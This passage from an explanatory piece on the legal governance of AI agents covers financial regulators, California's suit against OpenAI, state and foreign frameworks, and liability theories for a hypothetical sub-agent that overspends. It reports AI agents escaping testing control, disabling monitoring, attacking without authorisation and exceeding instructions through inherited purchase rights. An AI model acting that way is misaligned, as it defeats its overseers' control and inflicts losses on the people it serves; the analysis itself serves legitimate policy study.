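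Financial regulation may come closer to limiting the resources agents acquire. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) rules if their agents arrange borrowing, make payments easier or take investment decisions for consumers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A personal assistant that lacks the money for a flight its user requested might arrange a loan. Borrowing would be a subgoal of booking the flight, but it could bring the assistant's maker under rules it hadn't planned for, which gives the maker a strong reason to block borrowing altogether.

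Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that a retail assistant could concern all four regulators at once, and that the competition regulator had already published guidance for deployers in March. For the customer, the harder problem may be finding out what happened. The DRCF gives the example of someone trying to contest an agent's refusal of a refund when nobody can explain the decision. Chains of sub-agents make this worse. Wiggin, another law firm, quotes the DRCF's warning that errors spreading through systems of several agents may make responsibility harder to establish. A deployer can't avoid responsibility by blaming its agent, but it may be unable to tell which agent made the error.

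### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, neither written for AI. The first bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. The second lets officials act against a public nuisance, roughly a condition that harms or endangers a whole community.

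Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. He alleges that the company removed safeguards for testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and later withheld details from investigators. He writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

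Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order to change its practices would probably matter more than the civil penalties. The business practices law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted only 80 losses of control, and much higher if it counted every misled customer.

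The nuisance claim is ambitious. California courts have accepted similar claims over lead paint, but that was present in a great many homes. The July attack directly harmed few organisations, so Bonta has to rely largely on the danger to everyone else with an internet-connected computer. The claim about misleading statements seems more conventional, since a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did.

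OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The first argument is a weak defence if the problem was foreseeable, because it implies that the whole industry knew about it. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own publications about agents that disabled monitoring, so developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this incentive to stay silent, because developers could be penalised for not reporting them.

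The case had barely begun by early December, and Bonta's claims remain allegations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint.

### American statutes and standards

California also regulates the most powerful models through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York has passed a similar law.

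The California statute defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the July attack caused neither. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A cloud agent that wrongly spent $36,000 would fall far short of this standard. The law therefore helps the public learn about the most extreme cases but does little about everyday overreach.

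Federal work on agents has focused on voluntary standards, such as those planned under the initiative the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced in February. A widely used standard for agents' identities or permissions could still affect negligence claims.

### Approval and delegation in Singapore and China

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, give agents traceable identities, and decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. Its suggestions for those steps include high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as making a payment. A company that followed this advice would probably have required a person's approval before the cloud agent bought a year's worth of servers.

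China's guidelines of May 2026 address approval more directly than the AI Act does, by separating the decisions an agent may make itself from those that must involve its user. But companies still have to decide which category a particular purchase belongs in. Singapore's examples are more helpful for that, though China's guidelines have more force in sensitive sectors.

### Who pays when a sub-agent buys something

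Suppose the cloud agent starts a marketing sub-agent with a $20 budget to read billing records. The sub-agent inherits a login that can also make purchases, and it reserves servers for a year at $3,000 a month because that lowers the price per server. The company finds out a month later that it has committed to paying $36,000.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it. That leaves the question of who bears the loss when a program exceeds its instructions.

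**Agency law** deals with people who act for others, such as a purchasing manager who orders supplies for an employer. A court applying it would ask what authority the sub-agent had. The company gave it no actual authority to buy anything. But the cloud provider saw a valid login with permission to make purchases, which could amount to apparent authority. This means the company's own conduct made the provider reasonably believe the purchase was authorised. If so, the company would have to pay. It might also have to pay if it learned of the purchase and kept using the servers, because courts can treat that as accepting the deal.

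*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. In Kolt's example, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify when the agent should ask for consent or whether it may delegate to other agents. Agency law has long addressed such questions. For example, someone acting for another person generally needs that person's permission to appoint a sub-agent.

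Agency law doesn't fit AI neatly, because the standard American definition of agency requires two persons who both consent to the relationship. A court could treat the sub-agent as a mere tool, in which case the company might have to pay without any inquiry into authority. Its remedies also don't work on software. A purchasing manager who exceeds her authority may lose her job or have to repay the money, but the sub-agent has no job or savings. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all be inadequate for agents that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

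**Negligence** would ask whether somebody failed to take reasonable care and caused a foreseeable loss. The company might blame the developer for letting sub-agents inherit a purchasing login, and the developer might blame the company for creating such a powerful login. One traditional American test, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, treats a failure to take a precaution as careless when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

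where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. If blocking purchases takes an hour of someone's time, worth $100, and there is a 1% chance of a $36,000 mistake, the expected loss is $360 and the company should have blocked them. If the chance is only 0.2%, the expected loss is $72 and the same omission looks reasonable. Nobody has good figures for *P*, because the published incidents don't reveal how often agents overreach in ordinary work.

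The loss doesn't have to be foreseeable in every detail. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Hardly anyone would have predicted the order for live fish, but after that experiment a deployer can't easily claim that bad purchases are unforeseeable, and each further published incident makes such a claim harder to defend.

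The company's claim against the developer would still be difficult. Courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, particularly between companies that could have dealt with the risk in a contract. The developer's terms also probably limit what it owes. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees fundamental gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Negligence claims are more likely to succeed when brought by outsiders who suffer physical damage and never had a chance to negotiate.

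**A duty on the agent itself** is the most novel of the three theories. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or personhood, and require developers to design agents that obey the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal act even if its user demanded it. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which serves its user loyally and breaks the law when it expects to get away with it. The ICO states a similar goal, that agentic systems "must never take actions that break the law".

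Requiring a check before deployment could prevent harm that liability only compensates for afterwards. This is most attractive where nobody can easily sue, and *Law-Following AI* makes its strongest case for agents that work for governments, which often have legal immunity. Officials might have to show that such an agent follows the law before they could deploy it. The article leaves open which laws agents should follow and whether the requirement is justified in less critical settings.

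The proposal would do little about the $36,000 purchase. Reserving servers is legal, and the sub-agent's mistake was to exceed its instructions. A law-following agent might still make the purchase unless it also tried to stay within its authority. The duty wouldn't compensate anyone either, so somebody would still have to decide whether the company or the provider bears the loss. Training an agent to obey the law is also no easier than training it to obey a developer's standard. Some of the July agents attacked even though they knew they lacked authorisation.

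Small changes in the facts could change the answers:

| What happened | Agency law | Negligence | Duty on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The login allowed purchases and the provider had no warning | The company probably pays | A claim against the developer would be difficult | Probably not breached |
| The company had told the provider that its agents may not buy anything | The company has a good argument that it owes nothing | The provider looks careless for accepting the order | Probably not breached |
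| The sub-agent paid with a stranger's card | The stranger authorised nothing | The stranger may have a claim against the company | The agent should have refused |

The second row describes the only situation the company can create on its own. If it told the provider in writing that only the finance director may approve commitments, apparent authority would be much harder to argue. Removing purchasing rights from the login would be better still, because the provider's system would then reject the order and avoid a court case.
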